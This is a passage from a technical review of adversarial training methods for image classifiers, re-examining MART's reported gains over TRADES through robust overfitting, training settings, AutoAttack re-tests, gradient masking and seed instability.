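MART's robust accuracy under PGD-20 is 5.3 points higher than that of TRADES, at the same natural accuracy. This is a bigger improvement than TRADES makes over standard training in the same table.

The TRADES row gives a natural accuracy of 82.90% and a PGD-20 accuracy of 50.25%. Both figures exactly match the β = 4 row of the TRADES paper, and Wang and colleagues say that they used a weight of 4. A retrained network would be very unlikely to match both numbers to two decimals, especially with a slightly different ε and step size, so the figures probably come from the TRADES paper. If so, the table compares networks trained with different learning rates and weight decay, and the 5.3-point difference is not due to the loss alone. The FGSM and CW results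 must have another source, since the TRADES paper has no such results for ResNet-18.

The CW results in the last column are also not comparable with the "C&W" results in the TRADES paper, because the two attacks are very different. Carlini and Wagner proposed an attack that compares the true class directly with the highest-scoring other class, and Wang and colleagues use PGD to optimise this comparison within the ε-ball. Their CW attack is slightly stronger than PGD-20 on every network in the table. The TRADES paper reports 81.24% under "C&W" for the β = 6 network. That is less than 4 points below the network's natural accuracy and almost 25 points above its result under PGD-20, so the attack barely tested the network. It was probably closer to the original version, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works instead of the most damaging one within a fixed ball. Comparing the 81.24%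 with MART's 54.87% would wrongly make TRADES look 26 points more robust.

Wang and colleagues checked for gradient masking in three ways. Stronger attacks lowered accuracy more than weaker ones, attacks on the network itself lowered it more than attacks transferred from other networks, and SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients, did no better than PGD. These checks would expose severe masking, but they are less informative when PGD works reasonably well and still misses several per cent of the adversarial examples.

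On the larger WideResNet-34-10, Wang and colleagues report each network twice, at the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy and at the end of training:

| Training method | Natural accuracy | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | CW, best | CW, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% | 50.73% | 48.47% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 53.16% | 51.98% | 51.12% |
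| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 57.39% | 54.58% | 54.53% |

MART leads TRADES by 2.2 points at the best checkpoint and 4.2 at the last. MART's best accuracy under CW here, 54.58%, is slightly below its CW accuracy on ResNet-18, although this network is far larger and scores 3 points higher under PGD-20. The ResNet-18 CW figure therefore looks unusually high.

TRADES also leads standard training by less than it did in 2019, with a gap of 3.7 points at the best checkpoint in this table compared with 9.6 in the original paper. The TRADES figure is almost the same in both papers, but the standard network scores more than 5 points higher in this table.

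### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Both differences have to do with robust overfitting. In ordinary training, people usually train for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images keeps improving or holds steady. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that after a certain point in adversarial training, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting attacks on test images.

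Robust accuracy peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, and then declines. In one CIFAR-10 run of standard adversarial training, the first cut was at epoch 100. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 jumped to 56.8% shortly afterwards, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. It also fell by 6.6 points on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet (with a smaller ε of 4/255). Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves with lower peaks, but did not prevent the decline.

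Early stopping means keeping the network from around the peak. Zhang and colleagues did this for TRADES, and Wang and colleagues point out that the published TRADES result is the best that occurred during training. When Rice and colleagues gave standard training the same advantage, most of the gap closed:

| CIFAR-10 run | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|
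| Standard adversarial training | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES, rerun | 55.9% | 49.4% |

Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping alone can match the gains of virtually all the recent improvements on standard adversarial training. For TRADES under PGD, their numbers support this. TRADES and standard adversarial training are within a point of each other at both checkpoints, and each is ahead at one of them. The comparison is too limited to show that TRADES has no effect, because it uses one run of each method and leaves out natural accuracy. They also picked the best checkpoint using the test set instead of separate held-out images, so every "best" figure is slightly too high.

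Robust overfitting also explains why MART's lead depends on the checkpoint. On the WideResNet, all three networks peaked at epoch 76, just after the first cut in the learning rate. By the end of training, TRADES had lost 3.2 points of accuracy under PGD-20 and MART had lost 1.2. Nearly half of MART's lead at the last checkpoint therefore comes from TRADES losing more accuracy after the peak.

The best checkpoint is the fairer basis for judging the losses, because nobody who knows about robust overfitting would deploy the last one. A loss that overfits less would still be useful to someone who cannot afford to test every checkpoint, provided that the advantage is reproducible. (Later work found other remedies for robust overfitting, which can be combined with either loss.)

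### Weight decay, batch normalisation and the starting point of the attack

Early stopping cannot be the whole explanation. The standard network of Rice and colleagues was more robust than the one Mądry and colleagues had trained even without it. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, went through the published code to find out why, and found three differences between the implementations of TRADES and of Rice and colleagues:

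| Setting | TRADES code | Code of Rice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Batch normalisation during the attack | evaluation mode | training mode |
| Starting point of the attack | small Gaussian noise | uniform noise between −ε and ε |

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every update. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network, using the mean and variance of the current batch in training mode and stored averages in evaluation mode. Both settings are separate from the loss function, and papers often omit them or mention them only briefly.

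Pang and colleagues then varied the settings on a WideResNet-34-10 with ε = 8/255. They stopped every run at its best checkpoint and tested it with PGD-10:

| Loss | Weight decay | Batch normalisation | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | training | 86.14% | 52.08% |
| Standard | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | training | 86.07% | 56.60% |
| Standard | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | evaluation | 87.38% | 56.04% |
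| TRADES | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | training | 84.50% | 54.60% |
| TRADES | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | training | 84.04% | 57.41% |
| TRADES | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | evaluation | 85.48% | 57.45% |

The larger weight decay added 4.5 points of robust accuracy to standard training and 2.8 to TRADES, while natural accuracy hardly changed. With an even smaller weight decay of 10⁻⁴, standard training reached only 49.45%. The choice of weight decay can therefore affect robust accuracy more than the choice between the two losses.

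This is partly because networks with little weight decay learn faster and start to overfit earlier. But Pang and colleagues also tried cutting the learning rate before overfitting began, and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ still produced the most robust networks of the three common values.

The batch normalisation mode mostly affects natural accuracy. Across six network designs trained with the standard loss, evaluation mode raised natural accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed robust accuracy by about half a point at most. Pang and colleagues recommend evaluation mode because training mode also records the mean and variance at every intermediate step of the attack, which blurs the averages the network uses later. They also list the attack's starting point as a difference, but their main experiments do not vary it separately, so its effect remains unclear.

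With equal settings, TRADES keeps a small lead in robust accuracy over standard training. The lead is 2.5 points at the lower weight decay and 0.8 or 1.4 points at the higher one, depending on the batch-normalisation mode. Its natural accuracy is about 2 points lower in each case. Even this lead is uncertain. When Pang and colleagues trained and tested TRADES with ε = 0.031 instead of 8/255, a radius only about 1% smaller, robust accuracy in the last setting of the table rose from 57.45% to 58.54%. Such a small change in radius is unlikely to account for a whole point, so some of the difference is probably variation between runs.

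For the ResNet-18 comparison between MART and TRADES, Wang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with a weight decay of 3.5 × 10⁻³, 17.5 times the value in the TRADES code. However, they started from a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Each update shrinks the weights in proportion to the weight decay multiplied by the learning rate, so at the start of training their weights shrank 1.75 times as fast as those in the original TRADES runs. In the experiments of Pang and colleagues, raising the weight decay by a factor of 2.5 at a constant learning rate added 2.8 points for TRADES and 4.5 for standard training. If the TRADES row in the MART paper comes from the original runs, these settings could account for a good part of MART's lead on ResNet-18.

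### All three losses in one setup

Recent comparisons do not always include MART. *SORA*, for example, uses PGD-10 training and TRADES as its upper reference points for faster methods. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, did train networks with all three losses, as baselines for a method of their own. For ResNet-18 they used the same initial learning rate and weight decay as the MART paper, which makes their results a good test of the suspicion about the TRADES baseline. They trained for 120 epochs and set β to 6. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

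| Training method | Natural accuracy, best | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, final | CW, best | CW, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.28% | 50.29% | 45.86% | 49.31% | 43.25% |
| TRADES | 82.39% | 53.60% | 50.74% | 50.90% | 49.04% |
| MART | 81.91% | 53.70% | 48.63% | 49.35% | 44.92% |

At the best checkpoint, MART's lead over TRADES under PGD-20 is 0.1 points (10 of the 10,000 test images), down from 5.3 in the MART paper. TRADES scores 3.4 points higher than in that paper, and MART scores 1.9 points lower. The larger β can explain only a little of the improvement in TRADES, since robust accuracy rose by 0.4 points between β = 4 and β = 5 in the original sweep. The rest probably comes from the training settings, as the earlier weight decay experiments suggest.

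The pattern of overfitting is the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found on the WideResNet. MART loses 5.1 points between its best and final checkpoints, more than standard training does, while TRADES loses 2.9, so TRADES finishes 2.1 points ahead of MART. MART also falls behind on CIFAR-100, where it leads by 0.9 points at its best and trails by 1.7 at the end. MART's resistance to robust overfitting seems to depend on the network or the training schedule, so the loss does not reliably provide it.

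Liu and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-32-10, for 180 epochs and with a different learning rate and weight decay. Under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, standard training reached 48.77%, TRADES 55.14% and MART 56.44%. MART is 1.3 points ahead of TRADES here but 0.8 points behind on CIFAR-100. The lead of more than 6 points over standard training may not support the original claims, because this standard network is less robust than the best checkpoint of the much smaller ResNet-18. That suggests the figures come from late in training, when standard training has lost the most robustness.

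None of these figures includes a measure of spread, and Liu and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method than the baselines. But they had no obvious reason to favour either TRADES or MART over the other, and their ResNet-18 comparison controls for the settings that the original comparison probably did not.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, switching from PGD-20 to CW lowers robust accuracy at each method's best checkpoint by 1.0 points for standard training, 2.7 for TRADES and 4.4 for MART, which leaves MART level with standard training. On SVHN, standard training loses the most, at 10.4 points, followed by TRADES at 6.7 and MART at 4.8. Standard training beats MART there under PGD-20, by 59.01% to 57.70%, but trails it by more than 4 points under CW.

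## Re-testing the models with stronger attacks

Accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and for many published defences that bound turned out to be loose. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which runs with the same settings on every network, and re-tested dozens of defences with it. The measured robust accuracy of the network released with TRADES fell by about three points, roughly as much as for standard adversarial training. MART's fell further, to below that of TRADES.

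### The four attacks in AutoAttack

PGD takes steps of a fixed size. Large steps explore more of the ε-ball but overshoot the points where the loss is highest, while small steps lead to a nearby maximum that may not be the highest. With most step sizes the loss stops rising after a few steps, so a longer attack adds little. This fits the earlier result that 1,000 steps of PGD reduced the TRADES network's accuracy hardly more than 20 steps did.

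Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the attack. With 100 steps, it works like this:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ball.
2. At each step, follow the sign of the gradient and project back into the ball, as PGD does. The actual move is 75% of this step plus 25% of the previous move.
3. Check progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since the last check and that check left the step size unchanged.
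4. After halving, continue from the point with the highest loss so far.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with two losses, one of which is cross-entropy. On the TRADES network, the adaptive step size alone made little difference. The strongest of six PGD variants with cross-entropy left 55.21% robust accuracy, and Auto-PGD with the same number of steps and restarts left 55.08%.

The other loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which addresses the way cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits:

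$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}, \qquad r = \max_{k \neq y} z_k$$

Here r is the highest logit among the wrong classes, $z_{(1)}$ is the highest of all the logits and $z_{(3)}$ is the third highest. The numerator is negative as long as the prediction is correct, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the logits' scale. If the true class has a logit of 3 and the other classes have 2 and 0, DLR is −0.33. Multiplying all three logits by 10 leaves the prediction and the DLR unchanged, but the cross-entropy falls from 0.35 to 0.00005, and its gradient shrinks too. On one CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% robust accuracy, almost as high as the natural accuracy of 81.30%, while the full AutoAttack left 40.22%.

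AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which tries to turn the prediction into one chosen wrong class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The targeted loss uses a different denominator because, with the original one, the loss on a correctly classified image would always be −1 when the target class t had the third-highest logit. The attack runs once for each of the nine most probable wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. An untargeted attack moves the image at each step towards the wrong class that seems closest, which may not be the easiest to reach. Targeting lowered robust accuracy from 54.04% to 53.10% on the TRADES network, and from 50.26% to 41.74% on the network trained with MMA, the max-margin method.

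FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction, and succeeds if its length is at most ε. It approximates the decision boundary between the true class and a target class with a flat surface and moves towards it, using the gradients of the logits rather than those of a loss. Unlike PGD, FAB may leave the ε-ball, find an adversarial example outside it, and then shorten the perturbation.

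The Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 changes to random square patches of the image and keeps those that move the network's output scores closer to a mistake. It is usually the weakest of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, but it can find adversarial examples that the others miss. One defence used a discontinuous activation function, which makes gradients nearly useless. FAB found no adversarial examples against it, Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR, and the Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

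Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 networks had lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points.

### TRADES against standard adversarial training

The three networks most relevant to TRADES lost between 3 and 5 points. In the table below, the two numbers in a network's size are its depth and its width factor.

| Network | Size | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
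|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 34-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 34-10 | 84.92% | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.08% |
| Rice and colleagues | 34-20 | 85.34% | 58% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.42% |

TRADES led the network of Mądry and colleagues by 9.4 points before the re-test and by 9.0 after it. The two networks are the same size, so neither weak attacks nor network capacity can explain the lead. But according to the settings that Pang and colleagues collected, the TRADES network also used early stopping and trained for 76 epochs, while standard training ran for 200 epochs without early stopping. The lead therefore reflects the combined effect of the TRADES loss and early stopping.

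Under AutoAttack, TRADES scores 0.3 points lower than the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues. But that network is twice as wide, with about four times as many weights, and the two tests used slightly different radii.

We can estimate both effects. RobustBench, the public leaderboard of AutoAttack results, lists three other methods at both widths, and the wider network is 0.7 to 0.8 points more robust each time. At width 10, the network of Rice and colleagues would therefore probably score about 52.7%. Croce and Hein attacked the TRADES network at a radius of ε = 0.031 and the other two at 8/255, which is about 1% larger. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the TRADES network scored 52.54% under AutoAttack at 8/255. It also reports 52.34% for an early-stopped network from standard training. These three figures are so close that the released TRADES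 network has no measurable advantage over early-stopped standard training.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to TRADES, because the released network used the smaller weight decay that Pang and colleagues found to be harmful. Yang and colleagues later trained TRADES networks of the same size, which averaged 54.31% under AutoAttack. TRADES may therefore keep a lead of a point or two over standard training when both use equally good settings. This is consistent with the matched experiments under PGD, where TRADES led by about one point at the better weight decay.

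PGD with cross-entropy can overstate robustness by several points even for a network trained with plain cross-entropy, which helps in interpreting the MART results. The network of Rice and colleagues keeps 57.00% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 3.6 points more than under AutoAttack. The gap is 2.2 points for TRADES and 0.7 for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues reported 96% accuracy under PGD for both TRADES and standard training. Under AutoAttack, the released TRADES network scored 92.81% and the network of Mądry and colleagues scored 88.50%. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, the Square Attack was the strongest on both networks. The 4.3-point lead is only suggestive, because the original comparison may have used a different standard network.

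### MART against TRADES

MART was not among the defences in the AutoAttack paper, but two later sources cover it. RobustBench lists the WideResNet-28-10 that Wang and colleagues released, trained on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 unlabelled images. It compares most directly with RST (robust self-training), which applies the TRADES loss to the same kind of extra images on a network of the same size. Ma and colleagues tested MART and TRADES without extra data. Two of them, Ma and Bailey, had also worked on MART, so they had no obvious reason to make it look worse.

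| Network | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART, extra data | 87.50% | 65.04% | 56.29% | 8.75 |
| RST, extra data | 89.69% | 63.10% | 59.53% | 3.57 |
| MART | 83.62% | 55.84% | 50.94% | 4.90 |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 54.98% | 52.54% | 2.44 |

With extra data, MART goes from 1.9 points ahead of RST under PGD-20 to 3.2 points behind under AutoAttack. RST also has higher natural accuracy, so a trade-off between natural accuracy and robustness doesn't explain MART's deficit.

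The size of MART's drop is less certain. A copy of the AutoAttack repository on Ecosyste.ms lists 65.04% and 56.29% side by side for this network. But Wang and colleagues reported a natural accuracy of 86.30% with the 65.04%, while RobustBench measured 87.50%. The released network may therefore be a different checkpoint from the one in the paper, in which case the 8.75 points include the difference between the two checkpoints. (The figure for RST also varies slightly. Croce and Hein give its reported robust accuracy as 62.5%, which would make its drop about 3 points.)

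The comparison without extra data does not have this problem, because Ma and colleagues ran both attacks on the same networks. MART leads TRADES by 0.9 points under PGD but trails it by 1.6 under AutoAttack, and its accuracy drops twice as much between the two attacks. Ma and colleagues describe the networks only as variants of WideResNet, so the MART and TRADES networks may differ in size. However, Yang and colleagues trained both at the same size, three times each, and found a similar difference under AutoAttack, with 51.84% for MART and 54.31% for TRADES.

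Altinisik and colleagues reported 55.69% for a released MART network, which is well above both of these measurements. Their figure is close to the 56.29% on RobustBench, so they may have tested the network trained with extra data. That would explain why their figure conflicts with that of Yang and colleagues.

### The checks in the MART paper

Wang and colleagues ruled out gradient masking by comparing PGD-20 with FGSM, transferred attacks and the gradient-free SPSA. All three are normally much weaker than PGD, so PGD can outperform them all and still miss many adversarial examples.

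The transfer result is the least informative. MART's accuracy was 82.70% under PGD-20 perturbations computed on a separate ResNet-50, only 0.4 points below its natural accuracy, so the transferred attack barely tested the network. The check would have failed only if PGD run directly on the network had been almost useless as well. Results from a weak gradient-free attack also establish little. The Square Attack leaves the TRADES network with 59.43% accuracy, more than PGD does, but the network's true robust accuracy is at most 53.08%.

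SPSA is also limited because it still follows the slope of the loss, which it estimates from the network's outputs instead of using the exact gradient. If that slope does not lead towards an adversarial example, SPSA goes the wrong way, as a gradient-based attack would.

Ma and colleagues tested this kind of check on four defences whose robustness PGD overstated by more than 20 percentage points. All four passed all five of the usual tests. On one of them, Adv-Interp, PGD succeeded on 27.52% of images, compared with 23.06% for FGSM, 10.89% for a transferred attack and 24.80% for SPSA. With ε raised to 255/255, PGD succeeded every time, as it should, and 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images produced no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. Yet a better attack lowered robust accuracy from 73.05% to 45.07%. The problem was the loss, so searching without gradients did not avoid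 it. When Ma and colleagues gave SPSA the losses from the better attack, its success rate rose from 24.80% to 40.30%.

### Logit scale and low confidence

Very large logits can make cross-entropy attacks fail by causing their gradients to round to zero, but this is unlikely to explain MART's results. If the gradients rounded to zero on most images, PGD would barely reduce accuracy, but in tests by Ma and colleagues it reduced MART's accuracy from 83.62% to 55.84%.

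Low confidence can weaken the attack as well. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

so PGD pushes the image towards every wrong class at once, in proportion to each class's probability. Suppose that the true class has a logit of 2, its closest rival 1.5 and the other eight classes 0. The true class has a probability of only 0.37. The closest rival, which is the easiest target, gets 36% of the total weight on wrong classes, and the eight others share 64%. If their gradients point elsewhere, they can pull the attack away from the easiest target. Doubling all the logits raises the rival's share to 72%, and multiplying them by five raises it to 99.6%. The network's decisions stay the same, but the attack is now much better directed. An attack that uses the margin between the two highest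 classes, or DLR, has this focus at any scale.

If low confidence contributes to MART's larger drop, then replacing the cross-entropy in the attack should hurt MART more than TRADES. Most of the evidence supports this. When Ma and colleagues switched from PGD to Auto-PGD with untargeted DLR, robust accuracy fell by 2.9 points for MART and 1.3 for TRADES. MART also lost more than TRADES in the ResNet-18 experiments of Liu and colleagues when the attack changed from PGD-20 to CW. In the original MART paper, however, the same change on the WideResNet lowered robust accuracy slightly more for TRADES (4.4 points) than for MART (4.0).

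Ma and colleagues also ran a CW attack, which did no better than PGD on MART. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because their CW attack seems to have been weak in general. A network from standard adversarial training kept 51.49% accuracy under it, compared with 45.32% under PGD. A direct test would be to attack one MART network with cross-entropy at several logit scales and measure how much of the gap to AutoAttack disappears.

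### GAIRAT as a parallel case

GAIRAT, the reweighting method mentioned earlier, illustrates how an emphasis on difficult images can produce this weakness. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) starts from the observation that even large networks struggle to fit all their attacked training images. It proposes to spend the limited capacity on images near the decision boundary. As a measure of distance, it counts the PGD steps κ needed to fool the network, out of a maximum of K, and weights the loss on each attacked image by

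$$w = \tfrac12\Big[1 + \tanh\big(s + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)\Big]$$

where s is an adjustable constant. (The weights are then rescaled so that they average 1.) With s = 0 and K = 10, an image that PGD fools after 5 steps gets a weight of 0.5. A misclassified image has κ = 0 and gets almost 1. An image that survives all 10 steps gets less than 0.0001, so it practically drops out of training.

GAIRAT was much less robust to an attack that multiplies the logits by a constant before computing the cross-entropy. The way GAIRAT weights training images may explain this. Once an image survives PGD, the loss no longer rewards the network for becoming more confident about it. As a result, many images may end up only just robust to an attack based on cross-entropy, and a better-directed attack can still succeed on them.

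GAIRAT loses its advantage under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists a GAIRAT network trained with extra data at 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for RST on the same architecture. GAIRAT's test also used the slightly smaller radius of 0.031, which raised TRADES's score by about half a point.

Like GAIRAT, MART gives more weight to difficult images, but less strongly. Its soft weight applies only to the KL penalty, while the boosted cross-entropy still trains on every attacked image at full weight. The similarity makes low confidence a plausible explanation for MART's results under stronger attacks, but it does not show that the soft weight is the cause.

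### The margin term

MART's boosted cross-entropy may contribute more directly. The gradients derived earlier show that training on its margin term lowers the logit of the most probable wrong class and raises all the other logits, including those of the other wrong classes. Over many updates, this should bring the wrong classes' logits closer together. The gradient of a cross-entropy attack is then split among more wrong classes, as in the example with ten logits.

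Label smoothing also trains a network to treat the wrong classes alike, and experiments with it show that this can make PGD overestimate robustness. Ma and colleagues added strong label smoothing to standard adversarial training on a WideResNet-34-10. Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but under their own attack it fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the network had not become more robust.

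They give a similar explanation for MMA, which enlarges the distance to the nearest decision boundary and so tends to make all the boundaries equally distant. Its robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.18% to 41.44% under AutoAttack. This is lower than the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, although MMA used a smaller network. MART's margin term acts similarly, but nobody seems to have tested its effect separately. Training MART with and without the term, and comparing the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy, would isolate that effect.

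### Imbalanced gradients

Ma and colleagues describe a related problem that also affects margin-based attacks. The margin loss is $z_{max} - z_y$, where $z_{max}$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes and $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class. An attacker can raise the loss by increasing $z_{max}$ or by decreasing $z_y$. If these require opposite changes to the image, the attack follows whichever has the steeper gradient, even if that doesn't lead to a misclassification.

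In their toy example, the input is a single number that the attacker can move by up to 2 in either direction. The adversarial example is at −2, and the gradient of the wrong logit alone would have led the attack there. But the gradient of $z_y$ is much steeper and sends the attack to +2, where the prediction is still correct.

The gradient imbalance ratio measures this imbalance on real networks. It uses only the pixel values where the two gradients point in opposite directions. The size of the combined gradient is summed separately over the values where the wrong logit dominates and those where the true logit dominates. The ratio is the larger sum divided by the smaller.

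Their margin decomposition (MD) attack avoids the problem by separating the two aims. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it pursues only one of them, alternating between restarts. For the remaining 80 steps, it uses the full margin loss. In each stage the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks to zero. A targeted version, like targeted DLR, tries each wrong class in turn. The MD ensemble combines both versions with Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and FAB. All figures in this table are robust accuracies at 8/255:

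| Attack | MART | TRADES | Standard, early stopping | MMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 55.84% | 54.98% | 55.80% | 47.96% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 52.90% | 53.66% | 54.67% | 46.39% |
| MD | 51.50% | 52.74% | 52.94% | 43.82% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 50.95% | 52.53% | 52.35% | 41.72% |
| MD, targeted | 50.91% | 52.51% | 52.31% | 41.45% |
| AutoAttack | 50.94% | 52.54% | 52.34% | 41.51% |
| MD ensemble | 50.89% | 52.51% | 52.30% | 41.34% |

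Ma and colleagues count a network as susceptible if MD reduces its robust accuracy by over 2 points more than the best existing untargeted attack does. Six of their 17 networks meet this criterion, including MMA but not MART, whose accuracy falls by 1.4 points. The early-stopped standard network falls by 1.6, so MART looks unremarkable by this measure.

Compared with plain PGD, MD lowers robust accuracy by 4.3 points for MART and 4.1 for MMA, but only 2.2 for TRADES. MART is not among the six susceptible networks because DLR had already found most of the adversarial examples that PGD missed. Its imbalance ratio is also high, above that of two of the six. Ma and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since the ratio describes the gradients at the start of an attack and can fall as the attack proceeds.

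Imbalanced gradients may therefore partly explain MART's drop, along with low confidence and the margin term. The three are hard to separate because in each case a cross-entropy attack follows a poor direction, and the margin term could cause the other two. The size of the extra drop also depends on the baseline. Between PGD and AutoAttack, MART loses 2.5 points more than TRADES but only 1.4 more than early-stopped standard training.

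### Attacks stronger than AutoAttack

AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and other attacks have found lower values for unusual networks. RobustBench lists the best known estimate of robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure. This estimate is 7.40% for the defence with the discontinuous activation function, compared with 18.50% under AutoAttack. For a network with a differential-equation block, it is 64.20%, compared with 71.28%.

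For MART, RST, GAIRAT and the released TRADES network, the two figures were still identical in April 2026, so RobustBench had recorded no improvement from 2025 or 2026. Its record is incomplete, so there may be improvements it doesn't list. Zhang and colleagues' table of attacks on their own network includes one that lowers its accuracy to 52.92%, compared with 53.08% on RobustBench. The MD ensemble lowers AutoAttack's figure by 0.05 points for MART and 0.03 for TRADES, or five and three images out of 10,000.

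These improvements are far smaller than the gap between MART and TRADES, which is 1.6 points without extra data and 3.2 points with it. A future attack would have to find many more new adversarial examples against TRADES than against MART to restore the original order.

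## Repeated training runs in which TRADES overstates robustness

The re-tests with AutoAttack mostly covered released networks, usually one per method. But training also depends on a random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training images and the noise from which each attack starts. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained TRADES networks repeatedly with the same settings but different seeds. Some of these networks were far less robust than they appeared under PGD.

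### One configuration, two outcomes

Two of their CIFAR-100 runs, both with β = 3, show the difference:

| Run | Robust accuracy, PGD-10 | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24.4% | 20.3% | 4.1 |
| Unstable | 28.7% | 10.4% | 18.3 |

The unstable network looks better under PGD-10 but is about half as robust under AutoAttack. Anyone who uses PGD accuracy to choose between seeds, or between checkpoints in early stopping, would therefore pick the less robust network.

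On unstable networks, the Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, lowers accuracy more than PGD does. The Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, while PGD also uses the exact gradients and so should do at least as well. If the Square Attack succeeds where PGD fails, adversarial examples exist in the ball and the gradients led PGD away from them, which is gradient masking. On a network without gradient masking, such as the released TRADES network for CIFAR-10, PGD lowers accuracy more than the Square Attack.

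Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, lists this reversal among the standard signs of masking and argues that masking is a matter of degree. Masking can also occur without the reversal, as it did in four defences that passed every such check in the tests by Ma and colleagues.

### How often runs become unstable

The frequency depended strongly on β. The middle column below is for CIFAR-100 with a batch size of 256. The last column comes from a smaller set of runs in which the learning rate decayed during training, as it usually does in practice.

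| β | Unstable runs, constant learning rate | Unstable runs, decaying learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

Smaller batches and larger learning rates also made unstable runs more likely, and so did a harder task, with CIFAR-100 worse than CIFAR-10.

These samples are small. If one run in four were unstable at β = 6, ten stable runs in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. The decaying learning rate probably helps at β = 3, but if it made no difference, there would still be a 7% chance of finding all three of its runs among the stable ones. It clearly did not solve the problem at β = 1.

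Zhang and colleagues recommend a range of β that includes both the worst and the best of the three settings in the table. The best is 6, the usual choice, but the original TRADES runs used batches of 128, and smaller batches increase the risk of overstating robustness.

The finding also casts some doubt on the original measurements of the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues tested their sweep of β only with PGD-20, so masking could have inflated some of the figures at low β. However, the figures rise steadily with β and have no obvious outliers, and the problem is less likely to occur on CIFAR-10.

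### A surface on which the training attack fails

The TRADES penalty is the KL divergence between the network's predictions at the clean input and at the point where ten steps of PGD end. Training can lower it as intended, by keeping predictions steady throughout the ball around the input. Training can also lower it by producing a rugged loss surface, on which PGD gets stuck at points where the prediction has hardly changed. The penalty is then small even though the prediction is very different elsewhere in the ball.

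Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the attack and defence both using the distance between two predictions. This can't be the whole explanation, because standard adversarial training also uses a single quantity, the cross-entropy, for both. Unlike the standard attack, the TRADES attack doesn't use the label, and a little random noise determines its first direction. It can therefore end where the network is more confident in the correct answer, as in the cat-and-dog example.

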